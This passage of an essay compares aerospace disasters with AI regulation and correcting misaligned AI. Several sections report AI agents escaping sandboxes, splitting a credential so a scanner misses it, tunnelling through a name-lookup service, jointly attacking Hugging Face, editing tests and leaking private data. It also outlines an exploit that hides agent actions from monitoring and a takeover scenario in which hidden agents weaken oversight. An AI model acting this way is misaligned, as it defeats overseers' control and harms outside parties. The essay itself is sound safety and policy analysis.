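An airliner needs two main approvals. The FAA approves the design once, by issuing a type certificate. Each finished aeroplane then needs an airworthiness certificate, issued after an inspector finds that it matches the approved design and is fit to fly. The FAA can delegate much of this work to people on the manufacturer's payroll. Boeing had roughly 1,500 people authorised to act for the FAA, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

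For the MAX, the two organisations divided the work on the design into certification plans. The FAA kept more of them to itself at first, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91, or 87 per cent, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. An international panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the certification in 2019 did not think that delegating so much was unsafe in itself. Its complaint was that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. (Boeing's deception of the FAA's training group cannot have helped.)

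Boeing's authorised employees also had reason to fear their own managers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, made public by the House committee's 2020 report, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a finding. But the committee's staff also described how Boeing employees decided in 2013, with an authorised employee's agreement, to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because a new function might mean more certification and training work.

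A regulator with full legal power to refuse permission may still decide not to use it. The committee found that the FAA's own managers had overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour, including on how to protect the MAX's rudder cables from flying debris if an engine burst.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer selects to act on the FAA's behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face civil penalties. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA certified the MAX 7, the smallest version, only in August 2026, and AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) attributes much of the delay to the new requirements.

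Meanwhile Boeing was regaining the authority to certify its finished aircraft as airworthy. The FAA took over all approvals of individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and of the 787 in 2022, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (Claims Journal, 2026) instead links Boeing's loss of authority to the panel that blew out of a MAX in January 2024. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks. Their findings were similar, so the FAA let Boeing certify all its finished MAX and 787 aircraft again from 20 July 2026.

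Alternating weeks was a sensible experiment because it compared the company's inspectors with the regulator's on the same job. The result is reassuring about factory errors, although Boeing's workers presumably knew whose week it was. But we can learn almost nothing from it about the chance of another MCAS, because that system's dependence on one sensor was part of the approved design. An inspector could have checked every MAX against that design and found nothing wrong.

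All copies of an AI model are identical, so checking each one would be nearly pointless, and a certifying body would have to rely almost entirely on approving the design. Design approval is what went wrong with the MAX, and an AI regulator would have to grant it without a usable failure rate.

### What the law requires of AI developers

The European Union comes closest to having an authority that can legally stop a model on safety grounds. Under its AI Act, the makers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. They must notify the European Commission that they have such a model, but they don't need its permission to release it, whereas Boeing needed the MAX certified before airlines could fly it. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026. It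 can evaluate a model, fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, much as regulators grounded the MAX.

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban was removed in negotiations with the governor.

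| Law | In force | Can an authority block a release? | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Not in advance, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | Largely exempt, unless the use is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights |
| SB 53 (California) | Since January 2026 | No | The developer must assess catastrophic risks and send summaries to the state |
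| RAISE Act (New York) | From January 2027 | No | Duties similar to California's |

California's rule on internal use is relevant to misalignment because it requires developers to consider the risk that a model gets around human oversight. But the officials who receive the summaries can't order a developer to stop using a model, so a developer could report a grave danger and carry on using it while complying fully with the law.

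### How Washington stopped two models anyway

The US federal government has no licensing law for AI. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release and forbids officials to turn it into a licence. Developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before they share it with trusted partners, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The review is mostly about security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack.

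Ten days later, the government used an export-control directive to take two models off the market. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes the directive, which barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by switching off both models for every customer.

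The government did not specify its concern. Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak, a way for users to get past Fable 5's safeguards, which is a danger of misuse rather than misalignment. The company said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Access had returned by 1 July. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department never explained the controls.

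In late June the administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the federal scheme voluntary "in name only". The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The framework was still secret in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

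The US government has shown that it can take an AI model offline, so someone outside the developer can now refuse permission. But the government has published no standard that developers could use to predict when it will do this, and there is no sign that it has used this power because a model seemed to have aims of its own. NASA, by contrast, had a written standard for its O-rings but no outsider to enforce it.

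The administration's latest plan relies on promises from AI companies. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed a commitment to internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes this as continued self-regulation. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines that followed. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its safety controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

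Three bills before Congress would go further. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and public deployment, which would close the gap that the other laws leave. Most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, but the power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately. Londono (2026), who argues for lighter rules in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any of these bills would also have to survive a presidential veto.

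### METR's review of Anthropic

Outsiders already examine AI companies in some depth without any power over them. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

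METR had access to examples that do not appear in the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If an FAA engineer called the evidence for a new airliner far from adequate, we would expect the FAA to withhold the certificate until Boeing produced better evidence. METR could only publish its opinion, and by the time it did, Anthropic had already moved on to a newer model. Anthropic may not have ignored METR, but no rule required it to address METR's doubts first.

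Developers can also decide which outsiders may test their models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes September reports suggesting that the UK's AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The companies may not have had a free choice, since Conner raises the open question of whether the unpublished US framework prevents them from sharing models with foreign governments. Either way, an inspector that needs an invitation can't guarantee that it will test the next model.

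The auditors whom the six companies have promised to hire will face technical limits too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance and describes the lowest as the peak of current practice. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The scale mainly concerns whether an auditor can trust the developer, but a misaligned model might deceive both. The paper also calls for audits to cover internal deployment, and warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems keep changing.

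### When stopping helps a rival

Grounding the MAX endangered almost nobody. Airlines used other aircraft or cancelled flights. Boeing lost business to Airbus, but carrying those extra passengers did not make Airbus's aircraft more dangerous. Boeing therefore had no safety reason to keep the MAX flying, even though competition had given it a commercial reason to hurry.

AI developers do have such an argument. If a careful company stops, a less careful one may take its place, which is one of Decker's objections to a pause. The argument would be weaker if a regulator could stop every company at once, but no national regulator can. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the US framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, and relies on cooperation that nobody expected from Chinese developers.

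But the argument leaves out an important step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful developer's model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A rival's comparable model would have a 4 per cent chance, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival will release it. If the careful developer stops, the remaining risk is 0.8 × 4, or 3.2 per cent, so going ahead at 2 per cent looks safer.

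But this treats the two releases as alternatives. If the rival would release its model anyway, and the two risks are independent, going ahead raises the total risk from 3.2 per cent to 1 − (0.98 × 0.968), or about 5.1 per cent. Going ahead is safer only if it reduces the risk from the rival to below about 1.2 per cent. The careful developer might manage this by using its model to find and share better safety methods, or to defend against the rival's model, but it would have to show how. Taking the rival's customers is not enough if the rival keeps training models.

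The careful developer also gains from believing the argument, since it can keep selling its product. A manager at Thiokol who wanted to launch could not have claimed that a delay would endanger other astronauts. At an AI company, the claim that a delay would endanger others may be true, so colleagues will find it harder to tell a sound reason for going ahead from a rationalisation.

Refusing permission also protects a country less from a misaligned AI than from an unsafe aircraft. China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States did, which kept passengers in China off the aircraft regardless of what the FAA decided. A misaligned AI can still harm people in a country that has banned it if it runs abroad and acts over the internet.

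### Whether a licensing body would help

The best argument for a licence is that it settles in advance who has to prove what. Without one, an AI company's doubters can end up like Lund, having to prove that going ahead is unsafe. A regulator could require the developer to show that its model is safe enough, and refuse permission if the developer couldn't. It could also apply the rule to every developer in its territory, so that a company that stopped would not fall behind its domestic competitors.

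Some industry leaders accept part of this. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself under government supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities, including deception. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for deployment in the United States. Days after the proposal, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering something similar.

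One objection is that the body would have no standard to apply. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, and that a one-time certificate doesn't work for systems that keep changing. Just Security, a law and policy site, compares the problem with approving drugs. Scientists can test a compound with a known formula, but a model's behaviour depends on later training, its users and the systems it connects to. If a regulator demanded proof of safety, it might have to refuse every powerful model, but if it accepted today's tests, it might approve a model that passed because it recognised that it was being tested.

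I think this objection proves less than it seems to, since METR could say that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate without knowing the true risk.

A licensing body could also refuse permission until the developer supplied the missing evidence, such as records the model could not alter or audits repeated with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed. A misaligned model might still be approved, but the developer could no longer treat a lack of evidence as permission to deploy.

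The other objection is that the industry would capture the regulator. The FAA had decades of experience and clear legal authority, and Boeing still got its way too often. AI expertise is even more concentrated in the companies. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares developers that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. *Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026) draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow role and cannot replace public oversight. Public control has its own danger. The unexplained directive of June 2026 showed that a government can stop a model without giving reasons, which would also let it stop one for bad reasons.

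Both objections can be tested. Researchers could give a proposed licensing body the models meant for testing auditors, some of which have planted faults, and count how often it refused the faulty ones. The developer's own reviewers could judge the same models separately, without being told which had faults, much as Boeing and the FAA inspected aircraft in alternate weeks. If the outsiders did no better than chance, a licence would give the public false confidence. If they did well while the company's reviewers passed faulty models that would have been profitable to release, there would be a strong case for taking the decision away from the company.

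Testing the argument about rivals requires different evidence. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline for less than three weeks in June, which is too short to show whether competitors would speed up their training or cut back on testing. Customers did have time to look elsewhere, and usage records from those weeks could show how many switched to another company's model and whether that model had weaker safeguards. A longer halt would provide more evidence, particularly if rival developers had published their testing schedules beforehand, because outsiders could then check whether they shortened them.

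## Whether the first disaster can be survived and corrected

A regulator that wrongly approves an airliner can still ground it after a crash. The deaths in the 737 MAX crashes were permanent, but grounding the plane gave people time to find the cause and prevent more deaths. Air and space accidents are correctable in that sense. People who think an AI disaster would be different worry mostly about losing the ability to make repairs, which permanent harm does not always take away.

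### What fly-fix-fly needs

Decker expects fly-fix-fly, the cycle of failure and repair, to work for AI. The cycle requires that people able to investigate survive the accident and recover evidence of what happened, and that operators can stop the rest of the fleet while they investigate. The next version must also be similar enough to the last for the repair to work on it.

The Challenger accident met all four conditions. The crew died, but the people who could investigate were safe on the ground. Launch pad cameras had filmed puffs of dark smoke from the right-hand booster within a second of ignition, and salvage crews later recovered pieces of that booster from the Atlantic with a hole burnt through them. NASA grounded its three remaining shuttles for 32 months while engineers redesigned the failed booster joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters. The shuttles flew another 110 missions,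 and no booster joint caused another accident.

The MAX crashes also met these conditions. Divers recovered the Lion Air aircraft's data recorder within three days, and searchers found both of the Ethiopian aircraft's recorders the day after it crashed. Airlines parked nearly 400 aircraft. Boeing could load the repaired software onto those same aircraft, so the repair was certain to fit.

Even then, a first repair can fail. After foam destroyed Columbia in 2003, NASA worked on the problem for two and a half years before launching another shuttle. During that launch, a large piece of foam came off the tank but missed the shuttle. NASA stopped flying for almost another year while it worked on the tank again. The failed repair led to delay and expense, but nobody died, partly through luck.

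### Fifty years of practice

Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, according to Boaz Barak's *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025). Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, adds that deaths per trillion passenger-kilometres took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. At a steady pace, the death rate would have halved about every seven and a half years.

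He uses the figures to argue that AI safety won't happen on its own. Almost everyone in aviation wanted flights to be safe, and making them safe still took decades. He thinks AI developers don't have 50 years, because AI might go from the equivalent of a bicycle to a spaceship in ten. Their task is also less well defined. An airline can check whether each aircraft landed safely, but a general AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

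Counting years may exaggerate the handicap. A widely used AI model handles more tasks in a day than the world's airlines fly flights in a year, so its faults have many more chances to appear. Investigating those faults is slower. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the authorities learned of it only in September. By then OpenAI had started training and testing newer models. Delays this long make it hard to learn from faults, however many tasks a model handles.

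### When there is no second attempt

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, argued that trial and error doesn't work for existential risks, which he defined as those that threaten to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to permanently and drastically limit its potential. People usually manage risks by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it, but nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe after it happened. He added that we can't necessarily rely on institutions and habits that developed from our experience with other kinds of risk, which would include aviation's institutions and habits.

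Bostrom's argument is about how to treat a risk if it is existential. It doesn't show that AI poses one, although he did list a superintelligent machine with badly chosen goals among the possible existential risks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, uses the phrase "first critical try" for the first time developers run an AI that is capable of killing everyone. They can make any number of mistakes with weak systems, but this AI's alignment has to be good enough before they run it. Yudkowsky thinks people would eventually work out how to align such an AI if they could start again after every failure, so the problem need not be unusually deep to be deadly. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* similarly argues that, for at least some parts of the design, developers will have to rely on a theory of how the AI thinks, and that the theory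 must work on the first high-stakes attempt.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* uses a historical example to show why practice on weaker systems might not be enough. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and others improved on it for decades. When Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, he left out the brakes, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. Pumps don't need brakes, so seventy years of experience with pumps had not taught anyone to fit them. In the essay's hypothetical, a developer finds and corrects every sign of misalignment in one model, then trains a much more capable one. The old methods need only small adjustments to work on the new model, but it gets past the tests and out of the developer's control before anyone can make those adjustments.

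This story challenges the fourth condition of fly-fix-fly, that the next version resembles the last. The essay's author gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction through misalignment even if alignment turns out to be easy and the methods do carry over. One reader put the chance of something like the essay's scenario in the next ten years below 0.001 per cent, and offered to bet on it. Both numbers are judgements, because neither person had data from which to calculate them.

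A small calculation shows why the argument doesn't need disaster to be likely on any one occasion. Suppose that a technology has 20 serious faults, that people discover each one only through an accident, and that 5 per cent of accidents are unrecoverable. The chance of getting through all 20 is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

Even if 95 per cent of accidents could be corrected, one that couldn't be would probably happen before the technology became safe. The aviation industry was able to learn from hundreds of crashes because none of them threatened the people who studied them.

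The chance of avoiding an unrecoverable accident is sensitive to both numbers. It rises to 82 per cent if only 1 per cent of accidents are unrecoverable. If that share stays at 5 per cent but tests and near misses reveal 15 of the faults, leaving five for accidents to reveal, the chance is 77 per cent.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith relies on this second way out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by practising where the stakes are lower and the conditions similar enough until they have good reason to expect success. AI developers can also learn from failures that don't end the world, including failed takeover attempts that they catch. Carlsmith accepts that the main worry is whether such practice is possible with AI. Astronauts rehearsing a landing want the rehearsal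 to be realistic, but a misaligned AI might behave well throughout its rehearsals because it knows that a takeover attempt would fail.

Carlsmith also asks whether there has to be a critical try. He ties the idea to the first moment when AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. People might avoid giving any single AI that much power, and he thinks they should try to. It is harder to avoid giving it to AIs collectively if they work throughout the economy. He distinguishes four cases: one AI could take over alone, a group could take over by coordinating, AIs could all seek power in harmful ways at around the same time without coordinating, or they could do so over a longer period. A developer that checks only whether one copy of its model is dangerous would miss the last three.

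### One flaw in every copy

Aviation has already had a flaw shared by many machines. On every 737 MAX, MCAS relied on a single sensor, so the whole fleet was open to the same failure. Engineers treated common-mode failures as a hazard long before anyone worried about copies of an AI.

A 737 MAX failed only when its own sensor broke, and sensors broke at different times. Months therefore passed between the two crashes, and the authorities could have grounded the fleet in that time.

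Ordinary software can remove that delay. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. So millions of copies can fail together without any misaligned AI, and people can still repair them, as they did here, where nothing in the crashed computers worked against the repairs.

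AI agents can also tell one another what they have found. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent that discovered a way around a restriction could post it for the rest to use. The extent of the cooperation surprised Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators. Agents urged one another to risk failing their own tasks so the group could learn something useful, and several volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early. No 737 MAX ever made another more likely to crash, whereas a weakness that only one agent in a thousand would find can become available to all of them within hours.

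Barak doubts that misaligned AI has to end in catastrophe. He argues that what a misaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its current weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger. He similarly expects people to survive a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) as long as aligned AIs with much greater resources oppose it.

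That assumes the aligned AIs don't share the flaw. One reader replied that AIs are far more alike than people are, since the most powerful one can copy itself, and that separate systems might be misaligned for the same reason. Another thought that different companies would produce AIs with different values. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, the share of runs in which a model tried to attack an outsider ranged from 0 to 60 per cent across eight models, which gives the second view some support. But the models in the Hugging Face attack worked together even though they were not all identical.

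Another reader objected that if AI packed a century of technological progress into five years, defenders would have to counter every resulting lethal invention in time. Deflecting an asteroid headed for Earth in 1825 would have been possible in principle, but nobody alive could have done it. The 20-accident calculation applies here too, with inventions in place of accidents. Barak answered that he was not promising a guarantee, and that his argument applies where the misaligned AIs are as badly outmatched as North Korea is by the United States. Whether they would be depends on who builds what first, and the history of aviation can't help forecast that.

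Misbehaving agents also affect people who never agreed to use them. Passengers on the MAX didn't know about MCAS, but they had at least chosen to fly, and the damage was confined to the crash site. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Most of these organisations presumably didn't know that a test at OpenAI could affect them, so they had no reason to take precautions.

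### How well the repairs have worked

The best evidence that AI failures can be corrected is that developers have corrected some. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for days without supervision. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying. It was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat system, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and published them on GitHub, a public site. Another time, after a scanner blocked it for using a login credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them as the program ran, so that the scanner never detected it whole.

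OpenAI stopped using the model while it made changes. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

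OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the same day it realised that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. This is how Decker would want fly-fix-fly to work.

In a larger repair that followed, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of the training of GPT-6 Astra, while it improved isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that it held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, called the pauses a substantial step forward, though not a halt to all its frontier work. OpenAI also adopted a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

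On 20 September an agent escaped again. It was working on a research question without internet access but could still reach the service that translates website names into numerical addresses. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent used this service to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and according to TechSpot, staff took about two and a half hours more to end the run by hand.

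OpenAI paused its most capable models a second time, abandoned further training of the model involved, and planned a fresh run. Before restarting on 1 October, it barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) reports that the agents found, among other things, escapes from hardened virtual machines and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. Finding these in a deliberate exercise is much better than finding them through an attack on another company. BNN Bloomberg also reports that METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every such flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

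The September escape resembles the loss of foam from the shuttle's tank in 2005. In both cases, the first repair was inadequate, but the second failure did little damage and people had another chance to fix the problem. OpenAI was able to stop its fleet, though more slowly than it had planned.

It is harder to say whether repairs carry over to new models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built tests that tempted a model to break into the systems around its task instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. But in the UK institute's exercises, Astra tried to attack outsiders in about a third of runs. These exercises differed from OpenAI's tests, and Astra usually thought the responses were fake, so the results don't contradict each other. But they suggest OpenAI corrected a narrower fault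 than the one people care about. Mowshowitz had warned against concentrating on whatever would have prevented the last incident.

Repairing an AI can also make its next fault harder to find, which rarely happens with aircraft. Daniel Kokotajlo asked OpenAI what happens when its monitor catches an agent misbehaving during training. If the company discards the attempts it catches and trains on the rest, the attempts that fooled the monitor stay in the training data, and the model may learn to fool it more often. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that the company was trying to be careful about this and still had details to work out. Antibiotics are a closer comparison than aircraft repair, because a treatment that kills most of the bacteria leaves the resistant ones behind.

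The good record so far is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each of the 100 organisations that OpenAI contacted represented an independent incident, and none of the incidents was unrecoverable. With 95 per cent confidence, we could then rule out only the possibility that more than about 3 per cent of incidents are unrecoverable. If the rate were 3 per cent, the chance of having another 20 incidents without an unrecoverable one would be 54 per cent. The actual evidence is weaker still, because many of the incidents had common causes and involved less capable models than those that will follow.

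### Whether there will be another clear warning

Cotra argued in August, giving her personal view, that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning and might be the last one this clear. Six months earlier, in a typical publicly known case of an AI cheating on its task, a single agent edited its tests or looked up the answers. In July more than a thousand agents worked on shared projects that outlasted any one of them. She thought this was more than halfway from the earlier cases to a full AI takeover that began inside an AI company.

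She then suggested that after another jump of similar size, agents might try to keep a hidden group of copies running inside the company. She expected them to be capable of this within about six months, or around the end of February 2027. In her scenario, the hidden agents could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the agents could gain control of its operations and the development of later systems. If governments and armies depended on those systems by then, the agents might be able to seize power outright. Her six-month estimate covered only the ability to keep hidden copies running.

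Each step could fail, and there is no agreed scale for "halfway". The July agents were trying to pass a test, which is a different aim from gaining lasting power. Warnings have continued since Cotra wrote. OpenAI detected the September escape within minutes, but that agent was not trying to stay hidden for long, so catching it is little evidence that we would catch one that is. Cotra expects warnings to become less clear because later agents may work as hard to fool people as the July agents did to fool a scorer. She also worried that companies could cover up the problems, though the victim of an attack can announce it, as Hugging Face did.

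Her argument is strongest as an objection to assuming that the evidence will always be available. Fly-fix-fly can fail even when the catastrophe is survivable. If the agents corrupted the logs or the monitors, investigators might repair the wrong thing and put the same fault back into service.

Stopping every copy of a model is hardest when the developer doesn't control them. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because customers used them through its own computers. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers. Someone posted them publicly within about a week, and Meta's takedown demands did not get the copies back. If a released model turned out to be misaligned, its developer could publish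 a warning and a better version, but could not make anyone install it. By contrast, the authorities that grounded the MAX knew how many aircraft there were and who owned each one.

### What is permanent now

Several permanent harms have already happened. According to Kahn, OpenAI's agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images onto the internet, and the strangers who saw them can't be made to forget them. When the long-running model published its results on GitHub, OpenAI quickly withdrew them, but other people in the same programming contest had already seen the method. OpenAI lists six later record entries that credit it, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also used it in an entry. That leak did no obvious damage, but the model could have leaked a weapon design in the same way.

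The more serious possibilities are still forecasts.

| Harm | Status in late 2026 | Could people still correct the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents make private data or research public | Has happened | Yes, although the information stays out |
| Misaligned model with published weights | Recall is already impossible; serious harm of this kind is a forecast | In later versions, but not in every copy |
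| Hidden agents persist inside an AI company | Forecast; Cotra expected the capability by about February 2027 | Perhaps, if someone finds them |
| AIs disempower or kill everyone | Forecast | No |

Only the last row fits Bostrom's argument completely. The situation in the third row could lead to the one in the last, so whether the problem can still be corrected matters more than how much damage it has done. A hidden group of agents that had harmed nobody could be more dangerous than an attack that took down a hundred websites, because the attack's victims could still respond.

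### Finding out in time

Developers could measure part of this by holding unannounced drills and recording the time from the first alert until the last copy stops. In September that took more than two and a half hours. A delay of hours matters because the Hugging Face agents needed only about a day to set up a new message board after OpenAI had shut down the old one. Some drills should disable the automatic shutdown, since that is the part that failed.

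Outsiders could test whether repairs carry over to other failures by collecting a developer's past incidents and showing its engineers only half of them. The engineers would train the next model to avoid those, and the outsiders would test it on situations built from the other half. If the model improved about equally on both halves, the repair would have generalized beyond the incidents used in training. If it improved only on the incidents the engineers had seen, the developer would be fixing symptoms one at a time, and the 20-accident calculation would be relevant.

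Researchers could test Cotra's forecast before the date it gives. They could build a sealed copy of an AI company's network, assign a team to defend it, and instruct agents to stay hidden there for a month. If the agents kept failing, her timetable would look too short. If they succeeded, the defenders would learn how they did it without any real harm. Because the agents would be following instructions, the exercise would measure only their ability to stay hidden, not their inclination to do so.

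No drill can include an AI that really could take over, but researchers can track how drill results change as models become more capable. If each generation took longer to stop, and fixes for one worked less well on the next, developers would have reason to halt before models could take over, instead of counting on another accident to learn from.

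## Which lessons survive and in what form

People usually draw about ten lessons from Challenger and the 737 MAX. We can sort them by whether they depend on how people decide or on how the machine fails. A manager with a deadline is under much the same pressure whether the product is a rocket or an AI model, so advice about managers should carry over. Advice may not carry over if it assumes that a fault is visible or that the machine behaves the same in tests as in use.

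Some lessons about how people should act also depend on accurate records. People can be asked to report incidents, for example, but their reports are worthless if the records behind them are false. Such lessons can still hold if developers make sure the records are accurate.

| Lesson | Event behind it | Condition it needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who want to launch must show that it is safe | Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger's seals would fail | Someone can refuse when the proof is missing | Holds |
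| Past survival is not a safety margin | NASA kept flying with eroded O-rings | People tend to mistake luck for safety | Holds |
| Set limits beforehand and record every waiver | The joints had no temperature limit, and senior managers did not know about six waivers | Someone outside the project reads the waivers | Holds |
| Give objectors a route outside the launch chain | The engineers' objections stopped at Marshall | Objectors can use the route without losing their jobs | Holds |
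| Tell operators about safety-critical functions | Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual | The developer knows about the function | Holds |
| Report incidents so that others can learn | The Lion Air log did not mention the switches that saved the flight before the crash | The records are true | Holds if the AI cannot alter the records |
| Add backups | MCAS relied on one sensor | The backups do not fail together | Holds if the safeguards have different weaknesses |
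| Rely on operators as the last safeguard | Boeing expected pilots to correct MCAS | Operators have time, understanding and working controls | Holds if they have all three |
| Let the first disaster teach | Engineers repaired the shuttle and the MAX after the crashes | People can still investigate and stop the other machines | Fails |
| Infer safety from many clean tests | NASA test-fired the redesigned boosters before flying again | The machine behaves the same in tests and in use | Fails if the AI may recognise tests |

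### Who has to prove what

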